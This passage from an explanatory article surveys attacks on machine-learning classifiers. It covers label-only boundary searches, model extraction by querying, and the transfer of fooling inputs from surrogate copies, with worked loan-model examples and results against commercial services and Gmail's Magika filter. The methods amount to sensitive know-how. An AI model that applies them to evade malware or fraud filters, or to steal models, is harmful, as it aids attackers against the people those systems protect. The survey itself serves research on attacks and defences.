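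Finding g for one list of signs takes about 20 queries at the usual precision, but the attacker only needs to know which of two lists is better. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by testing two candidates at the same r. If only one changes the label, that one is better, and the comparison has taken two queries. If both do, the attack lowers r until one of them fails. A variant picks r using the median of typical boundary distances, which is most likely to fall between the distances of two randomly chosen candidates and so show which is better.

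### What 50 queries can do now

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues published a label-only attack that improves on this search in two ways. The first is how it chooses the starting signs. The attack uses the mathematical transform from JPEG compression to measure how much the image varies at each level of detail, from broad shading to fine texture. It then generates random noise with the same mix of detail and uses the noise's signs, all without querying the model. On ResNet-50, the label changed at an average r of 0.078 with these signs, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting direction and 0.518 for RayS's.

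Their explanation is that classifiers are most sensitive at the levels of detail where images vary most, but their figures only partly support it. For ResNet-50, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was above 0.9 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness, the part of the image to which the models were most sensitive.

Liu and colleagues' second change is to flip runs of neighbouring values with the same starting sign, rather than equal-sized blocks. An equal-sized block may contain some values that should rise and others that should fall, so flipping the whole block cancels part of the gain. A typical image has between 6,000 and 20,000 of these runs, depending on a setting, far fewer than its 150,528 values.

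The attack was tested on 200 images per model. The table shows the share of images on which each untargeted attack succeeded against ResNet-50 when no value could change by more than 0.05.

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
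| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The new attack helps most when an attacker can make only a few queries, because the older sign-based attacks perform nearly as well by 1,000 queries. The results also depend on the model. Against a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, the new attack succeeded on 30 percent of images within 50 queries, compared with 17 percent for ADBA.

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, run by Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. They say their method reduced the number of queries from the tens or hundreds that ADBA needed to "merely 10-20", but the averages in their detailed results ranged from 8 to 38 across two versions of the attack and two limits on the size of the change. At the stricter limit of 0.05, the version that adapts to each image averaged 19 or 20 queries on every service and succeeded on 75 to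 100 percent of images, compared with 33 to 83 percent for ADBA. ADBA averaged 105 queries on Imagga but only 26 to 28 on the other three services, so the main improvement on those three was in the success rate.

These averages include only successful attacks, which can make a weak method look efficient. In the ResNet-50 test with a limit of 80 queries, one version of a rival attack called Bounce had a median of 6 queries, while the adaptive version of the new attack had a median of 20. But Bounce succeeded on only 17.5 percent of images, compared with 64 percent for the new attack.

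Even with this caveat, the results show that hiding scores gives services like these little protection against an attacker who will accept any wrong label. That attacker may need no more queries than the loan applicant did with three entries.

### Getting one particular label is harder

These recent results are all for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, but impersonation requires a particular label. For an attacker to get through a face recognition gate, the model has to identify them as someone with access.

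In *GuidedRay* (September 2026), Yuan, Shen and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on another ImageNet classifier, DenseNet-121, using 1,000 images. For targeted attacks, they chose the target labels at random and gave the attacker at least one example image from the target class. The table gives their method's success rates.

| Query limit | Untargeted | Targeted, 1 example | Targeted, 30 examples |
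|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46.7% | 17.1% | 36.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.6% | 24.6% | 50.9% |
| 3,000 | 88.0% | 35.6% | 71.3% |
| 5,000 | 93.9% | 40.2% | 77.4% |

The targeted attacks did worse than the untargeted ones, even though they could change each value by up to 0.2 rather than 0.03. With one example image, fewer than half of the targeted attacks succeeded after 5,000 queries. Liu and colleagues' untargeted attack fooled ResNet-50 on most images with a limit of 50 queries.

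Much of the difficulty is finding a direction that reaches the target label at all. Yuan and colleagues tried directions based on the difference between the original image and a random image from another class. Only 0.5 percent of them led to the target label at any distance, compared with 10 percent when the second image came from the target class. Even those directions can fail because a list of signs records whether each value should rise or fall, but not by how much, so following it does not lead to the second image itself.

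GuidedRay therefore makes many variations of the example image by rotating, cropping or recolouring it, or by adding noise. It turns each variation into a list of signs and tests it with a single query. Once a list works, the attack switches to RayS's method of flipping blocks. Within 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a working direction for 42 percent of ImageNet images when given one example, and for 75 percent when given ten. RayS's original starting method found no working directions. This suggests that someone with many photos of the person they want to impersonate would have an advantage over someone with one, although the experiments did not use a face recognition system.

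In the same targeted test, HopSkipJump succeeded on 35.5 percent of images within 5,000 queries, close to GuidedRay's 40.2 percent with one example. HopSkipJump starts from the example image, so it always has a starting point.

Targeted attempts also appear to succeed less often when the model has more possible labels. On two sets of small images, with the same type of network and the same limit of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 81 percent of targeted attempts with 10 labels and 30 percent with 100. Adversarial training, which trains the model on altered images with their correct labels, reduced the success rate with 10 labels to 6 percent.

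Khine and colleagues found a similar gap when they measured how large a change remained after a fixed number of queries. Their attack uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. The attacker searches over changes to the code and adds the resulting difference in the reconstruction to the original image. After 10,000 queries against ResNet-50, the average Euclidean change was 2.4 for untargeted attacks and 12.8 for targeted ones, compared with 4.7 and 21.6 for HopSkipJump.

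The figures for targeted attacks may overstate how well the new method performs. When its starting point does not get the target label, the method adjusts that point by minimising a classification loss. This requires a classifier's scores and gradients, which an attacker who sees only the target model's labels could not get from that model.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Success rates depend heavily on how large a change the researchers allow. Liu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, using up to 1,000 queries per image. The adaptive version of their attack succeeded on 27 percent of images when the change was limited to 0.03, and on 86.5 percent when the limit was 0.10.

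The limits are meant to keep the change from being obvious to a person, but in many attacks only software checks the image, so the attacker can make a much larger change. An attacker who only needs the target label can skip the search and submit an ordinary image from the target class. The image only has to serve the attacker's purpose. For example, the intended viewers of a banned picture need to recognise it, but they may not mind if it looks grainy.

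When people do look at the images, the size of the change only imperfectly predicts what they will notice. Khine and colleagues criticise the usual measures for this reason and also report structural similarity, a score that compares patterns in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. After 10,000 queries in their targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the score averaged 0.96 for their method and 0.73 for HopSkipJump. Structural similarity predicts what people notice better than Euclidean distance does, but it is calculated with a formula and does not test whether viewers noticed the changes.

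An untargeted success may also be useless. If the model changes its label from one kind of cat to another, the attack counts as a success on the benchmark, but a filter that blocks all cats would still block the image. Brendel and colleagues mention a stricter test, in which the correct label must drop out of the model's top few guesses.

In most of these tests, a rejected query counts no more against the attacker than an accepted one, and the service never reacts. Limiting the rate of queries may not hinder attackers much. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, enough for 10,000 queries in under six minutes. A system that detects a stream of nearly identical pictures would be a bigger obstacle.

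## How does an attacker build a copy of the model?

Once an attacker has a surrogate model, they can search it freely, because it shows every score and slope and cannot suspend an account.

The basic procedure for building one, model extraction, is a loop:

1. Choose some inputs.
2. Submit them to the target model and record its answers.
3. Train the surrogate on the inputs and answers.
4. Submit fresh inputs to both models and count how often they agree.
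5. Choose more inputs, preferably ones about which the surrogate is least certain, and return to step 2.

Step 5 can save queries because some answers provide more information than others. Suppose the surrogate gives one application a 99 percent chance of approval and another a 50 percent chance. If those figures accurately reflect the attacker's uncertainty, the lender's answer to the first provides about 0.08 bits of information on average, and the answer to the second provides one bit.

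Machine-learning researchers use the term active learning for choosing which inputs to query, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes how later work on extraction built on it. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists disagreement as one guide to choosing queries. The attacker can, for example, train several surrogates and query inputs to which they give different answers. *Cutpurse* (2026), which deals with tables of data like a lender's records, pairs up inputs that received different answers and uses a binary search between them.

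### Four queries for the loan model

If the target model reveals scores and the attacker knows what type of model it is, the attacker may be able to calculate the weights directly. Suppose the lender from the earlier example now returns a probability of repayment

p = sigmoid(score − 2), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and approves the application if p is at least 0.5. This is the same rule as before, since p reaches 0.5 when the score reaches 2. A model of this form is called a logistic regression. The attacker can undo the sigmoid by taking the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals the score minus 2.

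| Income, balance, years | p | Log-odds | Difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.119 | −2.002 | |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.182 | −1.503 | 0.499 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.057 | −2.806 | −0.804 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.154 | −1.704 | 0.298 |

The blank application scores 0, so its log-odds give the threshold, 2. Each of the other rows changes one entry by one unit, so the differences in log-odds are the weights: 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3. The small errors come from rounding p to three decimals. With label-only access, the attacker needed 25 queries and could learn only the ratios between the weights.

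An application with no income would look odd, but any four applications that give independent equations will work. Coarser rounding doesn't protect the lender much either. If the lender rounded to whole percentages, the same four queries would give weights of about 0.48, −0.76 and 0.26 and a threshold of 1.99. An attacker using those figures would clear the card balance and claim an income of about 3.6. The lender would still approve the application, although 3.4 would have been enough. Changing income by 10 units instead of 1 would reduce the error, giving an income weight of 0.49.

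### Commercial prediction services in 2016

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used this method on commercial services. Amazon, BigML, Google and Microsoft all offered services that trained a model on a customer's data and returned precise confidence values in response to queries. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

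A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough, however much data the owner used for training. In local tests, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. Amazon's service converted numbers into ranges before applying the weights, so the attack had to find the edges of the ranges first. Copying a model that predicts people's income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents, and the copy matched the original on every input tested.

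Decision trees need another approach because they don't compute a smooth formula. A tree sends each input down a series of branches to an endpoint called a leaf, and every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and confidence value. Tramèr and colleagues used the label and confidence value together to identify the leaf. They varied one entry of the input at a time until the leaf changed, then found the exact threshold with a binary search. Copying a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves on BigML took 1,722 queries. It took only 1,150 when they left some entries blank, because BigML then returned the answer from partway down the tree.

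The obvious defence is to return only labels. Tramèr and colleagues tested how much this would raise the cost, using averages over several datasets.

| Model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050, or 827 for 99% agreement |
| Logistic regression, more classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200, with lower agreement |

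The 2,050 figure is for Lowd and Meek's algorithm, and the 827 figure is for a version of the loop above that picks inputs close to the surrogate's decision boundary. This method also worked best for logistic regressions with more classes, but for neural networks it was hardly better than choosing inputs at random.

Hiding the scores therefore multiplied the number of queries needed by 50 for the simplest models and by 100 for those with more classes. Whether that increase would stop an attacker depends on how expensive or difficult each query is. At the $0.0001 that Amazon charged for a prediction, 108,200 queries would have cost about $11. If a lender required documents with every application, even the 827 queries would be impractical.

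### Growing a training set from 100 digits

Random inputs are a poor choice for copying an image model, because almost all of them look like static. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tried training a surrogate on random noise, but it failed to learn. Their attacker sees only the model's labels and has only a few realistic images, so they devised a way to make more images.

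The attacker labels the first images by querying the target and trains a surrogate on them. For each image x, the attacker then creates a new one:

new image = x + λ × sign(slopes)

The slopes measure how the surrogate's output for the target's label changes as each pixel gets brighter, and λ is the step size, 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker queries the target with the new images, retrains the surrogate on the enlarged set, and repeats. The new queries test the target in directions where the surrogate's output changes, because that is where the attacker most needs to know whether the target's output also changes.

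If the surrogate has the signs of the weights right, applying the formula to the declined loan application (3, 2, 1) with a step of 0.5 gives (2.5, 2.5, 0.5), which is further from approval. Papernot and colleagues also tried reversing the step every few rounds. A reversed step would give (3.5, 1.5, 1.5), which is closer to the boundary than the original application. After nine rounds, a surrogate trained with reversals agreed with a neural network on 89 percent of test images, compared with 78 percent without them. The researchers suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels beyond the valid range.

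Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. If the attacker adds only 400 images in each round after the third, the total is 2,000.

To test the attack on a system they could not inspect, Papernot and colleagues had the company MetaMind train a network to read handwritten digits. They then drew 100 digits of their own on a laptop trackpad. The surrogate they built from these digits read only 67 percent of test digits correctly, compared with about 95 percent for MetaMind's model. Even so, most of the altered digits designed using the surrogate also fooled MetaMind's model.

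### What has changed since

Both papers are old and attacked small models, but their procedure is still in use. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses the version in which an attacker queries the target with a separate dataset and trains a copy on the scores, and calls it the standard setting. Later researchers mainly changed what the attacker needs at the start.

An attacker with many unlabelled images can build a surrogate with far fewer queries. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used MixMatch, a training method that also learns from unlabelled images by guessing their labels. With 250 queries to a model that sorts small photos into ten classes, they trained a surrogate that classified 88 percent of test images correctly. Ordinary training reached 53 percent with 250 queries and 87 percent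 with 4,000. But the unlabelled images were the target model's own training images, which few attackers would have.

An attacker with no suitable images can use "data-free" extraction. Wang and Luan describe how the attacker synthesises inputs and uses the target's answers to improve them. This requires less data but more queries. Such attacks usually need millions of queries, according to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a 2025 review of the field by Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues.

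Researchers have also used extraction on much larger models. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of commercial language models in 2024. It also treats the use of many accounts to copy a model as a current threat.

### An accurate copy can be the wrong copy

A surrogate can be judged by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the correct answer, or by its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the target. Suppose the lender's model makes the right decision on 90 of 100 past applications. A surrogate that gets all 100 right has perfect accuracy but only 90 percent fidelity. One that repeats every decision, including the ten mistakes, has perfect fidelity and 90 percent accuracy.

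Jagielski and colleagues connect the two measures to different motives. A thief who wants a working model without paying for its development cares about accuracy and would be happy for the copy to leave out the original's mistakes. Someone preparing an attack on the target needs fidelity. If the lender wrongly approves some applicants who are likely to default, a dishonest applicant wants to find those approvals, and a surrogate more accurate than the lender's model would not reproduce them.

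Overall fidelity can still mislead an attacker, because it is an average over many inputs. A surrogate can agree with the target on nearly all ordinary applications but put the decision boundary, where the attacker is searching, in slightly the wrong place. Jagielski and colleagues tested surrogates of a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The surrogates agreed with the network on 93.4 percent of ordinary test images, but on only 67.1 percent of images altered to fool the network and 60.2 percent of random images.

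These surrogates were trained with the same set-up as the target. When they also started from the same random weights and saw the data in the same order, agreement on test images rose only to 93.7 percent. Tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic were enough to produce a different model. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that training a surrogate can't produce an exact copy. The 93 percent figure is specific to this experiment, though. Their MixMatch surrogates reached almost 98 percent on photographs of house numbers, and Tramèr and colleagues got above 99.9 percent on small networks that returned scores.

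How closely a surrogate must match the target model depends on how particular the attacker is about which input gets accepted. Sethi and Kantardzic's surrogate for network-intrusion data was inaccurate, but it was good enough for an attacker who would take any accepted input. The loan applicant wants the smallest possible change, so they need a surrogate that matches the lender's model on applications close to their own. It is worse for the applicant if the surrogate approves an application the lender would decline, because they then get a refusal. If the surrogate declines one the lender would approve, the applicant only changes a little more than necessary, as in the example with rounded percentages.

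### Reading the weights of a neural network

Since training a copy leaves gaps, some researchers try to calculate the network's weights instead, as the attacker did with the logistic regression. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A graph of the network's raw score is therefore made of flat pieces joined at bends, and each bend shows where one unit switches on or off.

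For example, suppose the lender's model ignores card balances up to 2 and penalises anything above that, so that an applicant with an income of 3 and one year at the address scores

1.8 − 0.8 × max(0, balance − 2)

At a balance of 0, the score is 1.8, and raising the balance slightly doesn't change it. At a balance of 5, the score is −0.6 and falls by 0.8 for each increase of 1 in the balance. The attacker extends both lines and finds that they meet at a balance of 2. This takes two queries at each end to find the lines and a fifth at the meeting point to check that there is only one bend between the two ends. The attacker then measures how much the slope changes at the bend in the direction of each feature, which gives the unit's weights up to a common scale factor.

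Jagielski and colleagues used this method on networks with one layer of such units. With about 150,000 queries, they copied a network with 12,500 weights, and the copy agreed with the target on all 10,000 test digits. With 1.2 million queries, they copied a network with 100,000 weights, and the copy disagreed with the target on two of the digits. The attack requires the network's raw scores to full computer precision, which services rarely provide.

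Cryptographers have since tried to do the same with only labels, by looking for bends in the decision boundary. A method published in 2025 was claimed to need a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. But Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, pointed out that it can stall on a single unit that is almost always switched on. The attacker has to see the unit switch off to learn its weights, and this gets exponentially harder to observe in deeper networks. Ito and colleagues proposed a workaround that uses information from the next layer.

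*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made the extraction several orders of magnitude faster and extended it to LeNet-5, a small image network. In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained networks with several layers (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). Their copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 percent of inputs.

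Those networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each. The attacker also has to know the network's layout and be able to submit any numbers as input, to high precision. But an ordinary image file allows only 256 levels of brightness, and a loan form is even more restrictive. For now, an attacker with label-only access to a deployed model would do better to train a surrogate.

### Published results are hard to compare

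Published studies don't show which method gives the best copy for a given number of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found no measure of success common to all of them. Many left out fidelity, the measure that matters most for finding accepted inputs.

The attackers' advantages also differ from paper to paper. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the papers by what the attacker knows about the target's training data, design and outputs, which makes 24 combinations. They argue that attacks can be compared fairly only within the same combination. The most popular combination contained at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations contained none. Researchers also name attacks inconsistently. Some call an attack data-free only if it uses no real images at all, while others call it data-free if it uses none to train the surrogate, even though real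 images may have been used to build the program that generates the inputs.

Two fidelity figures can also measure different things. Ito and colleagues report 98 percent on random numbers, while Jagielski and colleagues report 93 percent on pictures of clothing and found that their surrogates did far worse on random inputs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* measures how closely the numerical outputs correspond instead of counting matching labels. The papers that test whether altered images also fool the target set different limits on the alteration, from 0.01 to 0.9 on a scale where 1 usually turns a black pixel white.

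The papers also cover a narrow range of targets. All but two of the 47 used at least one of three standard collections of small images, and none attacked the more advanced designs that led the rankings on such images. Oliynyk and colleagues found 50 more papers on other kinds of model, but considered them too scattered to support general conclusions. The evidence useful to a lender is therefore mostly the older work on linear models and trees, where the query counts follow from the mathematics and depend less on the experimenter's choices.

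### COMPAS, a copy made without queries

ProPublica built its model of COMPAS, the reoffending score that Hall mentioned, from past results. It did so to investigate racial bias, but an attacker could use the same method to game the score.

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, then fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated each one low risk or higher. Being under 25 and having more previous offences both raised the chance of a higher rating. With the other factors held constant, black defendants were also 45 percent more likely to get one.

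ProPublica also reported that COMPAS uses 137 questions, none of them about race. The regression had only a handful of inputs, including whether the defendant reoffended within two years, which had not yet happened when COMPAS produced its score. The regression summarized the scores and could not have replaced the model. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argued that ProPublica had misjudged how the score depends on age, and that this made race look important. Northpointe's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum in which age has a constant weight. To check this, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age. These scores should belong to people with a first arrest and no other risk factors, so age alone should explain the differences between them.

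The lowest scores followed a curve, not the straight line that the documentation implied. They dropped by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding a defendant's race reduced the typical error of their best model only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

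Rudin and colleagues are not quite right that ProPublica's mistake was to assume a straight-line effect of age in its regression. The published version sorts defendants into three groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), which can follow a curve, but only roughly. Rudin and colleagues estimate that the effect of age is about twice as large between 25 and 45 as between 18 and 25, yet the regression treats everyone aged 25 to 45 alike. Black defendants in the county tended to be younger, so some of the effect of age could still have shown up as an effect of race.

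Rudin and colleagues did not have people's answers to the 22 questions about work, education and drug use, so they had to assume that at every age, someone had the lowest possible risk on all of them. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm the reconstruction.

The same problem would affect an attacker who copied a loan model from past decisions. Suppose public records show the value of each applicant's home, but not their income. People with higher incomes tend to own more expensive homes, so a surrogate trained on home values might predict the lender's decisions well. But an applicant who exaggerated the value of their home would gain nothing, because the lender's model doesn't use it. An attacker who can query the model would discover this by changing only the home value and resubmitting the form.

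## Why does an input that works on the copy often work on the original?

A surrogate helps an attacker only if inputs designed on it also work on the target model. Researchers call this transfer. For an input to transfer, the two models only have to respond in a similar way to the change the attacker makes, even if they disagree about other inputs.

### The angle between two gradients

An attacker who has a surrogate can calculate the gradient of its score and change the input in that direction. The effect on the target model's score is roughly

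change in score ≈ ε × |g| × cos θ

Here ε is the length of the change, |g| is the length of the target's gradient (how steeply its score rises in its best direction), and θ is the angle between the target's gradient and the copy's. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. An attacker using the target's gradient would gain ε × |g|, and the cosine is the share of that gain the attacker keeps by using the copy's gradient instead. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this result in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* for changes measured by straight-line distance. They use loss, a measure of how wrong a model's answer is, instead of the score, but the reasoning is the same. The formula is exact for linear models and approximate for others.

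In the loan example, the lender's weights are 0.5 for income and −0.8 for card balance, so |g| is √(0.5² + 0.8²), or 0.943. The declined application has an income of 3 and a balance of 2. Its score is 0.2, and approval requires 2. Suppose the attacker leaves years at the address unchanged and moves income and balance by a total distance of 2, in a direction computed from a surrogate.

| Recommended direction (income, balance) | Cosine | New income, balance | Lender's score |
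|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53, −0.85 (the lender's own) | 1.00 | 4.06, 0.30 | 2.09 |
| 0.60, −0.80 | 0.996 | 4.20, 0.40 | 2.08 |
| 0.80, −0.60 | 0.93 | 4.60, 0.80 | 1.96 (declined) |
| 0.80, 0.60 | −0.08 | 4.60, 3.20 | 0.04 (declined) |

The surrogate in the third row gives income too much weight, and the application just misses approval. Moving it 2.05 instead of 2 would have been enough. The surrogate in the last row counts debt in the applicant's favor, so no distance would help.

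An attacker can therefore make up for a slightly wrong direction by changing the input more. For this reason, Demontis and colleagues design inputs that the surrogate misclassifies as confidently as possible, rather than inputs that barely cross its decision boundary.

On images, a surrogate's gradient is useful even when it is poorly aligned with the target's. In a picture with 150,528 values, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.002 with the target's gradient. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 0.1 is almost 50 times better aligned.

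### Simple copies and steep targets

Demontis and colleagues tested their analysis on models that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. Each target learned from 5,900 images and each surrogate from 5,900 others, and the attacker never queried the target. The researchers trained a simple and a complex version of each type of model, mostly by varying regularisation, a penalty that limits how closely a model fits its training examples.

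Within each type, the complex targets had steeper gradients and were easier to fool. The simple models were better surrogates on average. A complex model's score has many small bumps that depend on which examples it was trained on, and an attack on it tends to stop at the top of a bump that the target doesn't have. Simple surrogates did about as well with a fifth of the training images, although the changes designed on them had to be larger.

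The same patterns appeared in a test on Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but could not remove any, because removing them might break the app. The result differed for random forests, which combine many decision trees. They were easy to fool on digits because some trees split on tiny differences in brightness. In one tree, raising a single pixel from 0 to 0.028 was enough to fool it. Random forests were much harder to fool on malware, where the attack changed too few features to affect most of the trees.

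An attacker can't measure the cosine in advance, since that would require the target's gradient. They can choose a simple surrogate and hope.

### The early results against hosted models

The best-known transfer rates come from Papernot and colleagues, whose method of growing a training set by querying the target appears in the previous section. MetaMind's model misread 84.24 percent of the digits they altered using a surrogate whose training began with 150 standard test images, and 78.72 percent when the training began with their own trackpad drawings. They also built logistic regression surrogates of models hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries for each. Amazon's model misread 96.19 percent of the altered digits, and Google's misread 88.94 percent.

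These figures are historically important because they showed that attackers could fool a remote model using only its labels, but the conditions were easy. The images were small grey digits, and each pixel value could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had also created all three target models by uploading a standard set of digits to the services. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, the same type as the surrogate. A neural network surrogate with the same number of queries reached only 87.44 percent against Amazon's model.

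Any wrong answer counted as a success, too. As the changes grew larger, MetaMind's model read most of the altered digits as fours or eights, so the attack would have worked better for someone who needed a three to pass as an eight than for someone who needed it to pass as a one.

On traffic signs, where the researchers trained the target on their own machine, the rate was between 64 and 69 percent. Inputs made with the least accurate of the three surrogates transferred at least as well as those made with the others. This fits the formula, because accuracy on ordinary images doesn't determine the angle between the gradients.

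### Copies of a different type

Transfer is much less reliable when the surrogate and the target have different designs. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran many of them under the same conditions. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate to alter 1,000 photos, changing each pixel value by at most 0.063. They then tested the altered photos on other models, counting any wrong label as a success.

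| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step along the gradient | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps, with gradients averaged over nearby images | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |
| GRA, one of the strongest methods | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

The attack with ten small steps almost always fools ResNet-50, but it fools other models less often than the cruder one-step attack does. The ten-step attack seems to exploit details that only ResNet-50 has. Averaging the gradients smooths out those details, much as a simple surrogate does in the analysis by Demontis and colleagues.

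Even these tests may overstate how well attacks transfer. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, point out that published attacks often use the target's training data or the number of classes it recognises. The researchers found that this knowledge, which a real attacker may lack, inflates the measured transfer.

Getting a chosen label to transfer is harder still. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) describes three methods of generating images using ResNet-50 as a guide. The researchers then tested the images, unchanged, on five other classifiers. The chosen label appeared among a classifier's top five guesses in 20.7 to 30.1 percent of cases, depending on the method. Impersonation would usually require the chosen label to come first, which is a stricter test. Some of the original images already had the chosen label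 in the top five. When the researchers excluded those, the lowest figure fell from 20.7 to 16.7 percent.

### Mismatched data and class balance

An attacker who builds a surrogate has to guess the source of the target's training data, the model's architecture and the balance of the data, meaning the proportion of training examples in each class. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023), whose acronym refers to these three factors, tested what happens when the guesses are wrong. The researchers collected photos from both Bing and Google for three tasks (bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women), then trained three network designs at four levels of balance, which gave 72 models. They used each model as a surrogate against all the models for the same task, with seven attacks and six simple image edits such as blurring, for a total of almost 13,000 tests.

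The clearest obstacle was a difference in design between the surrogate and the original. Attacks that worked well between networks of the same design almost stopped working between networks of different designs, even though the researchers allowed heavily degraded images. In 24 to 30 percent of comparisons, depending on the task, a simple edit worked better than an attack designed on a surrogate, and most of those cases involved different designs. An attacker who has guessed the design wrongly may therefore do better by covering part of the picture with a black square, which requires no surrogate.

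When the target model was trained on four times as many images of one class as of the other, attackers could make images of the rarer class pass as the common one, whatever the class balance of the surrogate's training data. Making the common class pass as the rarer one was extremely difficult. Malware and fraud detectors are often trained on few harmful examples, and their attackers want to make harmful inputs pass as harmless, which is the easier direction.

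Alecci and colleagues also disagreed with Demontis and colleagues, concluding that simple surrogates are not always best. The two findings don't really conflict, because Demontis and colleagues' claim applies only to models trained with the same algorithm, while Alecci and colleagues measured complexity by counting parameters across different network designs.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) got much higher transfer rates in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, which tested five detectors of deepfakes (AI-altered images of faces). Their attacks changed each value by at most 0.035. The table shows how often each attack made the target give the wrong answer.

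| Detector and images | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector, familiar images | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Different detector, familiar images | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Same detector, new images | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Different detector, new images | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

Serrano and colleagues trained the surrogates and the targets on the same collection of faces, so their experiment doesn't show what they infer from it, that attackers don't need access to data like the defender's. The "new" images came from a second collection, which they used only for testing. In their table, PGD did about ten percentage points worse on familiar images when the detector was switched, and no worse on new ones.

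### A production malware filter

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker targeting Gmail loses by working from a copy. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's type and send it to a scanner for that type, so a file that Magika misidentifies goes to the wrong scanner. The researchers tested Magika on 1,130 files of 113 types, with Google's permission.

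Google had published Magika, the exact model Gmail was using, so an attacker didn't need a surrogate. Changing ten bytes of a file made Magika misidentify it about 90 percent of the time. To test what would happen if Google kept its version private, the researchers trained a copy with the same design on similar data. The copy differed only in its random starting point and the order of the examples. Ten-byte changes designed on this copy succeeded only 35 percent of the time.

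An attacker can recover most of the success lost between copy and original by training more copies and looking for changes that fool all of them, since such changes are less likely to depend on the quirks of one model. With enough copies, these attacks succeeded almost as often as attacks on the original itself. Hiding which parts of each file the model reads made transfer harder, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 varied copies still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

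Google has since deployed a version that scrambles the input with a secret key before passing it to the model. Against this version, an attacker with 512 copies trained on other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that byte counts are an imperfect measure of difficulty, because nobody looks at the bytes and a malware author could change many more. Besides fooling Magika, a malicious file had to get past Gmail's other checks, which the researchers demonstrated with one PDF.

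### Letting the copy propose and the target confirm

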